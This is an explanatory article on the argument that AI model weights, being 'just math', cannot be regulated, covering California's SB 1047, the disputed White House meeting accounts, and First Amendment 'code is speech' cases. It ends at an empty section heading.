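# "You can't ban math": the argument that AI model weights cannot be regulated

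## What model weights are and what the slogan claims

"You can't ban math" is an argument against laws that restrict artificial intelligence models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers. People who use the slogan conclude that a law against such a file is absurd, unenforceable, or a violation of free speech. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have made similar arguments, as did opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of very large models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The slogan's wording comes from earlier disputes over encryption.

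A model's weights are the numbers stored in its file. Training sets them, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. How much the slogan proves depends a good deal on what this means in practice, so it helps to start with an example small enough to work by hand.

### A layer with four weights

A language model consists of many layers, and each layer takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. It then needs four weights, in two rows: (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.25). To get an output, multiply each input by the matching weight in the row and add up the results. For the inputs (1, 2):

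- first output: 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1.5
- second output: 2 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5

That is matrix multiplication, which schools and universities everywhere teach. With the same inputs and procedure, changing a single weight, the 2 in the second row, to −2 changes the second output to −2 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = −1.5.

Between layers, a network usually adjusts the results, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zeros. With that step added, the original layer passes on (0, 2.5) and the altered one passes on (0, 0), so changing one weight leaves the next layer with only zeros as input. In a language model, the first list of numbers represents words or pieces of words, and the last one scores the candidates for the next word.

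Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random numbers. It runs a piece of text through the network, compares the output with the word that really came next, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the output closer. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. If the target for the second output above had been −1.5, training would have moved both weights in the row by small steps and ended near (1.2, −1.35), even though changing only the 2 to −2 would also have given −1.5.

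*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), an AI researcher's critique of SB 1047, prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, then one of the strongest models available for download. They are numbers like 0.0005 and −0.0016. The code that runs the model is fewer than 300 lines long, and nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. Howard notes that the numbers do nothing on their own, but that someone can still use them to do harm. People who shorten his point to a slogan often leave out that qualification.

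### From four weights to a trillion

Mistral Large 4 is a current full-scale example. Mistral, a company in Paris, put the model's weights online in late October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the count at about 1.05 trillion. The file's size depends on how many bits are used to store each weight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, the weights take up about 2.1 terabytes. At 4 bits, they should take up about 525 gigabytes. Unsloth, a firm that makes compressed versions of open models, lists a 4-bit file of 605 gigabytes in its guide *Mistral Large 4*, which works out to about 4.6 bits per weight on average.

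Either version fits on a portable drive. Rounding the weights this coarsely changes the model's predictions less than one might expect. In Unsloth's tests, the 4-bit version agreed with the original on the most likely next word-piece 97.8% of the time. The smallest version, at 233 gigabytes, agreed about 91% of the time and can run on a well-equipped desktop computer.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training that produced the file took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, which works out at nearly six million processor-hours. Running the finished model on an input, called inference, takes far less computing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version runs on four processors.

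The word "math" in the slogan can refer to two things. One is matrix multiplication, an operation that anyone may perform and that no serious proposal would forbid. The other is a particular file of a trillion numbers in a fixed order, produced by an expensive industrial process. If the numbers were shuffled, the same multiplications would produce gibberish. Knowing how to multiply matrices doesn't help anyone obtain the file.

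How well Large 4 performs depends heavily on the particular numbers in its weights, even when the kind of arithmetic stays the same. Between the preview in early October and the release three weeks later, the company changed the weights through more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Stanciuc reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%.

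### Open models, closed models and recall

During those three weeks Large 4 was a closed model, meaning the developer kept the weights and let others use them only through a hosted service. From 29 October it was an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The largest open-weight models are bigger than Large 4. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (The Standard, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so Moonshot must have published them at around 4.5 bits each.

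A developer that finds a problem in a closed model can retrain it, put filters around it, cut off a customer or switch the service off. None of these measures works on a file that strangers have already copied. The copies send no data back to the developer, and they still run if the original page disappears. A licence may legally forbid some uses, but it does not physically prevent them.

Fine-tuning makes the loss of control more complete. It is further training that starts from finished weights rather than random ones, and it takes little computation. Howard's example was Qwen 2, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and their version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status. Howard recognized that a Western reader will welcome this change but the Chinese government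 won't. The same technique can also remove a model's refusal to help with crime. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, but that figure applies to the file as published, and someone else with the right hardware can train the refusals away.

### What a law can act on

"Regulating AI" can mean putting a rule at any of several points in a model's life:

- Training. A rule can impose duties on anyone who starts a very large training run. Lawmakers usually define "large" by a compute threshold, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). SB 1047 set its line at 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in cost, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25.
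- Release. A rule can require tests or permission before a developer publishes weights, or forbid publication outright.
- Export. A government can demand a licence before anyone sends weights abroad or gives them to foreign nationals.
- Hosting. Companies that run a model for customers can have to screen those customers, keep logs or block certain requests.
- Use. The law can punish what a person does with a model, such as fraud, and most legal systems already do.

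The slogan is strongest against a rule on release, because such a rule would stop people from publishing a list of numbers. It is weaker against a rule on training. Training is also arithmetic, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP doesn't affect anyone working on a laptop, and a hall full of processors is hard to hide and hard to describe as speech. A rule on hosting governs a commercial service, much as existing law governs banks, whose work is also largely arithmetic. The slogan hardly applies to a rule on use.

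Some people who say that AI is just mathematics do so to argue for rules on its use. Good Science Project's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, published while SB 1047 was pending, compared AI to words, wheels and spreadsheets. Fraudsters use spreadsheets, and the law deals with them by prohibiting fraud. Good Science Project accepted the objection that a brain is also "just math" in this sense and can still do terrible things, but replied that we govern brains through laws on conduct, not by regulating synapses. Howard reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wanted the law to cover deployment, meaning running a model inside a working system, but not release.

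This position is more careful than the slogan because it doesn't claim that mathematics is harmless or beyond the law's reach. It leaves open whether rules on conduct are enough for a model that nobody can withdraw. People who expect the worst misuse to be rare and punishable will think they are, while people who fear one catastrophic use by someone the threat of prison doesn't deter will want a rule that applies before release.

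### The slogan in the encryption disputes

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the FBI pressed for a ban on encryption that did not guarantee access for law enforcement, according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. US export rules also treated encryption as a munition, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged those rules in court. A later article on Human Progress describes two Senate bills of 1991 as a declaration of war on math.

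The dispute resumed in the mid-2010s, when technology companies and privacy groups clashed with US police and intelligence agencies over strong encryption, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recounted at the time. In September 2016 the technology blog Techdirt put the slogan on a T-shirt. *Math Is Not A Crime*, the post advertising the shirt, makes two arguments. The first, a matter of principle, is that encryption consists of mathematics and the law should not make people criminals for doing mathematics. The second, a practical one, is that because encryption is just math, somebody else can do the math too and build their own encryption whatever the law says.

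Readers found the weakness in this argument within half an hour. One commenter pointed out that a digital image is also a string of digits, and asked whether possessing images of child abuse should therefore be legal. Another agreed that it should, at least for the bits themselves, and would have punished only the abuse. Most people will not go that far, and anyone who won't must accept that the law can regulate a file even though it is a number.

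The best-known exchange took place in Sydney on 14 July 2017, when the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, was announcing a law to make technology companies help police read encrypted messages. A journalist, whom BuzzFeed identified as Asha McLean of ZDNet, asked, "Won't the laws of mathematics trump the laws of Australia?" Turnbull called the laws of mathematics "very commendable" but said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia," according to the government's transcript, *Press Conference with the Attorney-General* (PM Transcripts, 2017).

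People have laughed at this ever since. Lin (2017), in *The Laws of Mathematics and the Laws of Nations*, thought it absurd on its face, but also thought Turnbull had missed a decent answer. Technical experts had concluded that a system with a way in for the police is always less secure than the same system without one. A company can still build the less secure system, and a government can demand it without contradicting any theorem, provided it admits that everyone's security will suffer. Lin thought both camps were correct but were talking about different things.

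The argument changed when it moved from encryption to AI. In the encryption dispute, there was a technical result about what the government was asking for. There is no similar result against a rule on weights, since it is mathematically possible for a company to keep a file off the internet. Techdirt's practical argument changes too. A competent programmer can write a working encryption program from a published description, but a description of Large 4 is of little use without the data and the thousands of processors. Copying the model takes only a download, so "somebody else can do the math" is a strong argument once a model is on thousands of hard drives but a weak one before its release.

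### Three claims

The slogan, then, bundles together at least three claims:

- The category claim: weights are mathematics, and so not the sort of thing a law can sensibly restrict.
- The speech claim: publishing weights is protected speech.
- The enforcement claim: a restriction on weights cannot work.

People often move between the slogan's claims without noticing, but proving one does not prove the rest. The factual half of the category claim is that weights are just numbers, which does not establish that publishing them is protected speech. A list of stolen credit card numbers is also just numbers, and a thief who posts it for other thieves to use has no free-speech defence. Nor does speech have to be mathematics to be protected, since a newspaper editorial is protected too.

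Neither of these settles whether a restriction would work. The weights of Large 4 were as mathematical on 6 October as on 29 October, and for the three weeks in between, the company restricted them effectively by keeping them on its own servers. Pirated films are not mathematics in any interesting sense, and copyright law may forbid sharing them, yet people share them. An American court would strike down an order censoring a pamphlet even if the order had completely suppressed it.

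The Sydney press conference shows that the claims are distinct in practice. Shortly after Turnbull's famous answer, a reporter asked him what he could do about companies outside the G20, or about terrorist groups that used their own encryption. The reporter was raising the enforcement claim, which the supremacy of Australian law did not answer. Turnbull conceded that the problem had no single quick fix, according to PM Transcripts.

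## The case that restricting weights means restricting mathematics, and its use against SB 1047

The category claim owes much of its popularity to Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has put billions of dollars into AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI. He therefore has a financial interest in whether AI is regulated. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) quotes two of his posts. In 2023 he wrote that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism." In March 2024 he wrote, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips." The mention of chips adds little to his case because governments routinely restrict physical goods, so the argument depends on the word "math."

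Horowitz explained the argument in The Innermost Loop's interview *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded on 13 February 2026. He recalled telling a White House official that AI is math at its core, so a government that restricts models is "outlawing math in some way," either by forbidding parts of mathematics or by limiting how much of it people may do.

The point about limiting quantity is the stronger half of Horowitz's argument, because a compute threshold does count arithmetic steps. A defender of Horowitz could add that a government able to impose duties at 10^26 steps could later impose them at 10^20, which would affect far more people. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that setting a threshold is absurd, just as the possibility of a higher tax doesn't show that taxation is absurd.

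### The disputed White House meeting

Horowitz says he was stunned when the official answered that the government could do this: "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics." The official supposedly added that some of that work is still classified.

Andreessen had told the story 19 months earlier, on a podcast in which the two men explained why they were backing Donald Trump. Fortune reported his version, which he called "verbatim." In it, the official said the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and the research "vanished." The official said the government could do the same for AI, and would "classify any area of math" it thought was leading in a bad direction, "and it will end." Andreessen said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

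Both versions contain the comparison with nuclear physics, but Horowitz has the official claiming a power and citing a precedent for it, while Andreessen has the official announcing a plan to use that power. If Andreessen's wording is accurate, Horowitz left out the most alarming part, perhaps only because he was summarizing an old conversation.

Neither account names the official. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile article from June 2026, reprints part of the 2024 podcast that lists people the investors had met: chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. That passage does not attribute the remark to any of them. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024 and notes that it is unknown whom Andreessen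 met or how the others remember the meetings.

Andreessen made a separate claim about the same meetings, and people often conflate the two. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said AI would come down to "two or three companies" under government control, and that founding a startup was pointless. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion column, found this credible but acknowledged that it was one man's perspective. Horowitz had put it more mildly on the July podcast. Techdirt quotes him as saying the White House believed that "only a few companies will be able to field big models." That is a forecast about the industry, and many people who had no plan to control it shared that view.

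Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed the claim that the administration planned to protect a few companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told the journalist Bari Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration but had never heard such a plan. His denial is some evidence against the claim, but OpenAI would have been an obvious beneficiary of the plan, and he could speak only for meetings he attended. He also didn't address the remark about physics.

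David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed Andreessen's account in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). He replied "True," then took a jab at Biden staff who had gone to work for Anthropic. The post brought the story a larger audience, but the story still rests on the word of two business partners with the same political and financial interests. An account from someone else in the room would help a great deal.

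Biden's public policy was milder than either version of the story. His executive order of October 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests, but it did not classify any mathematics. Even if Andreessen's quotation is exact, it is evidence that one official wanted to go much too far and a good reason to be wary of that official, but it doesn't show that the law can't regulate weights.

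### What SB 1047 required

California's bill is a better test because its text is public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024, and it changed so much by August that a fair criticism of one version may not apply to the next. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covers the March text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covers the text with amendments proposed for a hearing on 18 June.

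| | March 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance on benchmarks | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| Main safety standard | Certify that the model lacks hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk |
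| Shutdown duty | Full shutdown, or "kill switch" | Covers only copies the developer controls | As in June |

Under the benchmark clause in the March text, the law could have covered later, cheaper models if better training methods let them match the performance of a 10^26 model. The June text dropped the clause and required a run to pass both the computing test and the cost test. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 steps would eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law.

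The extreme harms listed in the June text of SB 1047 include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also include harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity.

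Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause one of these harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use the model commercially or publish it. Outside audits were to begin in 2028.

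SB 1047 also covered companies that rented out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. It required them to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

The March text of SB 1047 came fairly close to "outlawing math" in one provision, which required a developer not to start training a covered model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic misuse remained. The Assembly committee's summary of the June text contains no such ban on training, only the ban on use and release. The committee correctly said that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned models above a compute threshold, but the bill did ban publishing a model under certain conditions.

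The shutdown duty alarmed many people who publish open models, since they can't recall copies. The June text dealt with this by classing even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" and applying the duty only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch."

Under both the March and June texts of SB 1047, the attorney general could ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

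The August amendments weakened the bill further by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," a standard used in negligence law, and by removing the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered too few models, because it selected them by size and cost when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His veto message didn't rely on the argument that restricting weights means restricting mathematics.

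### Howard's argument about released models

Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher whose critique of the bill supplied the ten Llama weights, made a far more exact case than Andreessen did. In its short form, set out by Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, it runs roughly like this:

1. Releasing a model means handing someone the numbers of a mathematical function.
2. That person can change the numbers, and the developer can't prevent it.
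3. Changed numbers make a changed model. In practice, altering fewer than 0.1% of them can transform its behaviour.
4. So nobody can give an assurance that a released model can't be used to cause harm.
5. SB 1047 demanded such an assurance, and it counted modified copies.
6. A developer could therefore comply only by keeping the weights, so the bill was in effect a ban on open release above the threshold.

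He compared it to making a microwave manufacturer promise, under penalty of perjury, that its ovens would stay harmless after a customer rebuilt up to a quarter of the parts. No one would sell microwaves on those terms. People would have to take their food to a microwaving service, much as they now send questions to a company that hosts a closed model.

The first three steps are right, but the fifth depends on the version of the bill. The March text asked developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, including one that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. But a developer who couldn't certify this could instead comply through safeguards and testing, and one who certified in good faith but was wrong could stay in compliance by promptly reporting the error and stopping operation of the model. Howard published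 this post on 28 June. Ten days earlier, the Assembly committee's proposed amendments had removed the exemption based on certification and made "reasonable assurance" against "unreasonable risk" the bill's central requirement.

He also gave the threshold in two different ways. In the 28 June post, developers are responsible for a model even after changes to as much as 25% of its *weights*. In Howard's longer post of 17 June, the limit is 25% of the original *computation*. These differ because a brief round of fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model while using very little computing. By the hearing, the threshold was a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30% of the computing used for the smallest covered model.

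His objection to the bill still holds with the corrected figure. For a model at the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the 0.03% in his Qwen example comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which someone else would have become the responsible developer. The original developer would therefore have had to consider what strangers could do to its model in an afternoon. The committee's assurance about kill switches doesn't address this.

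The argument is weakest in its move from the fourth step to the sixth. It is a mathematical fact that different weights make a different model, but whether a few hours of fine-tuning can give a model the ability to help someone kill thousands of people is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from model to model. Removing a refusal takes little work because the knowledge the model was withholding is already in the weights, while adding knowledge that was never there usually takes more.

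A developer can test for this by attacking its own model before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test can't prove that no one will ever make the model more dangerous, but it could plausibly support the "reasonable" assurance that the bill's June 2024 text required. The August 2024 text required only "reasonable care", which was easier to meet.

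So Howard's conclusion holds only for some models. The bill did forbid releasing a model that would pose an unreasonable risk of mass death once someone had cheaply modified it, as its supporters intended. For other models, it required tests and paperwork. Howard still has a good practical point about borderline cases. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a company lawyer considering a $10 million fine and a possible deletion order may well advise against publishing a model that the bill would have allowed. We can't know how many releases this would have stopped, because the bill never took effect.

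Howard wanted the law to cover uses of models instead, including election interference, discriminatory screening of job applicants and deepfakes. As an alternative, he was willing to make developers responsible for how others use a model, provided nobody had changed it. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, took a similar position during the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, arguing for rules on the safety of products built with models instead of on the models themselves.

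The two sides may have disagreed less than their public fight suggested. In an update to his June post, Howard reported that the Assembly committee had told him the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was originally meant for systems, as he had been recommending. But he conceded that his proposal had a limit, because other people can strip the safeguards out of an open-source system and a law can only make that illegal.

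### Brains, photographs and other files

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to the claim that AI models are just math at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, according to Hays. He argued that neurons fire and add up signals, so by the same reasoning nobody should have been afraid of Hitler. "The whole universe is math," he said. Anthropic had supported SB 1047, so he too was defending a position in the debate over the bill.

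He argues that if a description fits everything, we can't use it to decide what to leave unregulated. This works against the slogan, but the analogy is imperfect. A file of weights is a list of numbers that anyone can copy, whereas a brain is something mathematics can describe. A defender of the slogan could say that this difference is what matters. Other files are therefore a better comparison, and the law already regulates many of them.

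Copyright in digital films is a familiar example of the law restricting information that can be written as numbers. US trade secret law explicitly protects formulas, so being mathematical does not exempt information from the law. A developer that keeps its weights secret would want to rely on that law if an employee stole them.

Regulators have also acted against trained models that were as much "just math" as Llama is. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about face recognition and about what happened to their pictures when they closed their accounts. The order made the company delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

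A British proposal comes closer to a rule on possession. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would have made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition included electronic information as well as programs, so the offence could apply to someone who had a fine-tuned set of weights on a hard drive but had not yet generated any images.

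These examples refute the category claim in its simple form, but its defenders have a good reply. Each of the laws addresses a specific wrong. Copyright protects an owner, trade secret law punishes a theft or a breach of confidence, and the FTC was taking away gains from deception. The British offence covers tools made or adapted to create abuse images, but not an ordinary image generator just because a criminal could misuse it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have restricted a general tool because of what some unknown person might later do with it.

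Howard develops this argument with a history of general-purpose tools. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission before publishing, whereas the United States later left the press free and passed narrower laws against things like libel. Howard argues that computers, the internet and encryption all caused similar scares, and that governments eventually adopted targeted rules for each. He adds that pen and paper can help someone design a cancer drug or a weapon of mass destruction, and that nobody can make a pen that works only for the drug.

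SB 1047 distinguished between a model and a pen. Its March text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and the final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that could talk a novice through each failed step in a laboratory might give a would-be poisoner a large advantage that a pen does not. Its usefulness for homework and cancer research would not reduce that danger. Governments already restrict access to dangerous pathogens on similar grounds, before the holder has done anything wrong, even though researchers need the same pathogens to develop vaccines.

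But a language model may have millions of legitimate users, far more than a pathogen has, so a mistaken restriction would do much more harm, including by preventing safety research that outsiders can do only with access to the weights. The evidence for restriction was also thin in June 2024. The Assembly committee strongly backed the bill, but described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." It was asking legislators to burden a general tool because of a forecast, and whether they should have done so depends on how likely and how bad they thought the predicted harm was.

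## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the United States, a law against publishing model weights would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. People who claim this protection argue that putting a file online is publishing, and that the government needs a much better reason to stop someone from publishing than to stop them from selling an unsafe product.

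American courts have treated source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The strongest version of the argument is that researchers exchange weights for similar reasons, so a law that requires developers to get a licence before posting weights is a prior restraint, a legal restriction imposed before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even where the law could punish the speaker afterwards.

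In 2024, when the US Commerce Department asked for views on open-weight models, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, led a joint comment warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue," according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). The comment said only that courts "may find" a First Amendment problem. CDT (2024) was just as careful in its own submission, advising that the government may need to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) stated more bluntly that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models.

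The most ambitious version of the argument treats weights as data rather than code. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights encode a huge body of human speech that people selected with care. Courts protect a newspaper editor's selection of other people's writing, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that the same protection applies to social media companies that curate posts. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, design or distribution of language models, including SB 1047, should face strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it usually can't. He excludes models of things like protein folding, which he assumes get the same protection as scientific data.

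### What the code cases decided

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the paper describing it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him. It found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work, so the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The panel limited its ruling to source code as cryptographers used it. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version a machine runs, because it had seen no evidence that people use object code to express anything.

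The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. So the most famous precedent for "code is speech" is not binding on any court, including those in California, where many of the big AI developers are.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code he wrote to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read either. But the court told the lower court to review the export rules under intermediate scrutiny rather than striking them down itself. That test allows a restriction if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing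 speech and burdens speech no more than that interest requires.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech because programmers could read it, but upheld an injunction against posting it. The court held that copyright law applied because of what the program could make a computer do, and that this capability was not speech. The decision still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

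"Code is speech" therefore overstates these cases. In Rozenshtein's view, *Bernstein* establishes only that being code doesn't stop something from being speech. A publisher may gain little from winning that point, since the publisher in *Corley* won it and still had to take the program down.

### Kerr's padlock and the printed guns

The law professor Orin Kerr soon found a flaw in *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it is a way of exchanging information about programming. Kerr replied that everything is a good way of conveying information about itself. For example, the best way to explain a new padlock design is to let someone take the lock apart, but that doesn't make the lock speech.

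In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit adopted this reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for printing guns at home, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Krause (2026) wrote for the court that code can be speech, but that purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment. The court cited Kerr and rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because a score has no purely functional use and code often does.

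The ruling tells judges to look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a machine
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't include these facts. The court never decided whether the gun files were speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argued that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code.

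The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, under *Junger*, source code counts as speech from the start, and its function matters only when the government defends the restriction. In the Third Circuit, a court can end the case because of what the code does, before the government has to defend the restriction. The petition adds that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks.

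*SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond in a case about whether code is speech. That doesn't mean the Court will take the case. If it does, its ruling will probably shape the law on weights too.

### Whether anyone can read weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had drawn a similar distinction for weights in 2024. He printed the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyse it by computer to tell what the weights mean. He argued that weights are much closer to object code than to source code because people mostly use them to make a machine perform inference. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree that weights are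 predominantly functional and conclude that sharing them is conduct, not speech.

This is mostly persuasive, though the comparison with object code is less conclusive than it seems. Rozenshtein says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but Krause reads *Corley* as presuming that the First Amendment protects both object code and source code when one programmer is communicating with another, because a person can understand either. Someone who publishes weights in New York could make the same argument about communicating with interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a trained network.

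*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, June 2024) points out that leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Small networks are easier to interpret. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition, the kind of adding one does on a clock face. Training had produced a method that turned the addition into rotation around a circle.

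That is a lovely result, but it helps the speech claim less than one might hope, because nobody had put the idea into the weights for a reader to find. The researchers learned about the network as an anatomist learns about a frog, so Kerr's point about the padlock applies here too. Better interpretability will make weights more informative, but that alone won't make them a message from anyone.

Some releases look like scientific communication. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published a set of models called Pythia, with 154 saved stages of training for each, so that others could study how models change during training. That is fairly close to what Bernstein was doing with Snuffle. Pythia should have a strong claim to protection under the Third Circuit's test, while a trillion-weight commercial model that nearly everyone downloads to run should have a weak one. A state might therefore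 be able to apply a law to Mistral that it could not constitutionally apply to EleutherAI.

Another argument is that weights are speech because they are information. Defense Distributed made this argument about its gun files, citing a 2011 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause replied that the remark wasn't part of the Court's holding, and cited cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as tools, like compasses, even though they are full of information. Rozenshtein similarly argues that even if the First Amendment protects raw scientific data, people use weights mainly to get a computer to do something, and rarely as a description of the world.

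Paradis has a good answer to the simple form of the readability argument: nearly all electronic speech, including a song on a CD, is unreadable until software decodes it. But a CD player plays the particular song the musician recorded, while a model produces text that nobody chose, in answer to questions its developer never saw. Paradis accepts that models are more abstract than recordings but doubts that this difference matters under existing doctrine.

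Paradis's argument is stronger when it concerns the selection of training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts will differ from one trained on MSNBC, and a law that penalized a developer for choosing one over the other would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. But SB 1047 didn't regulate that choice. *NetChoice* may also support his argument less than he suggests, since Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds that almost every justice in that case expressed some doubt about whether using AI tools counts as protected speech.

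### The rights of people who want the model

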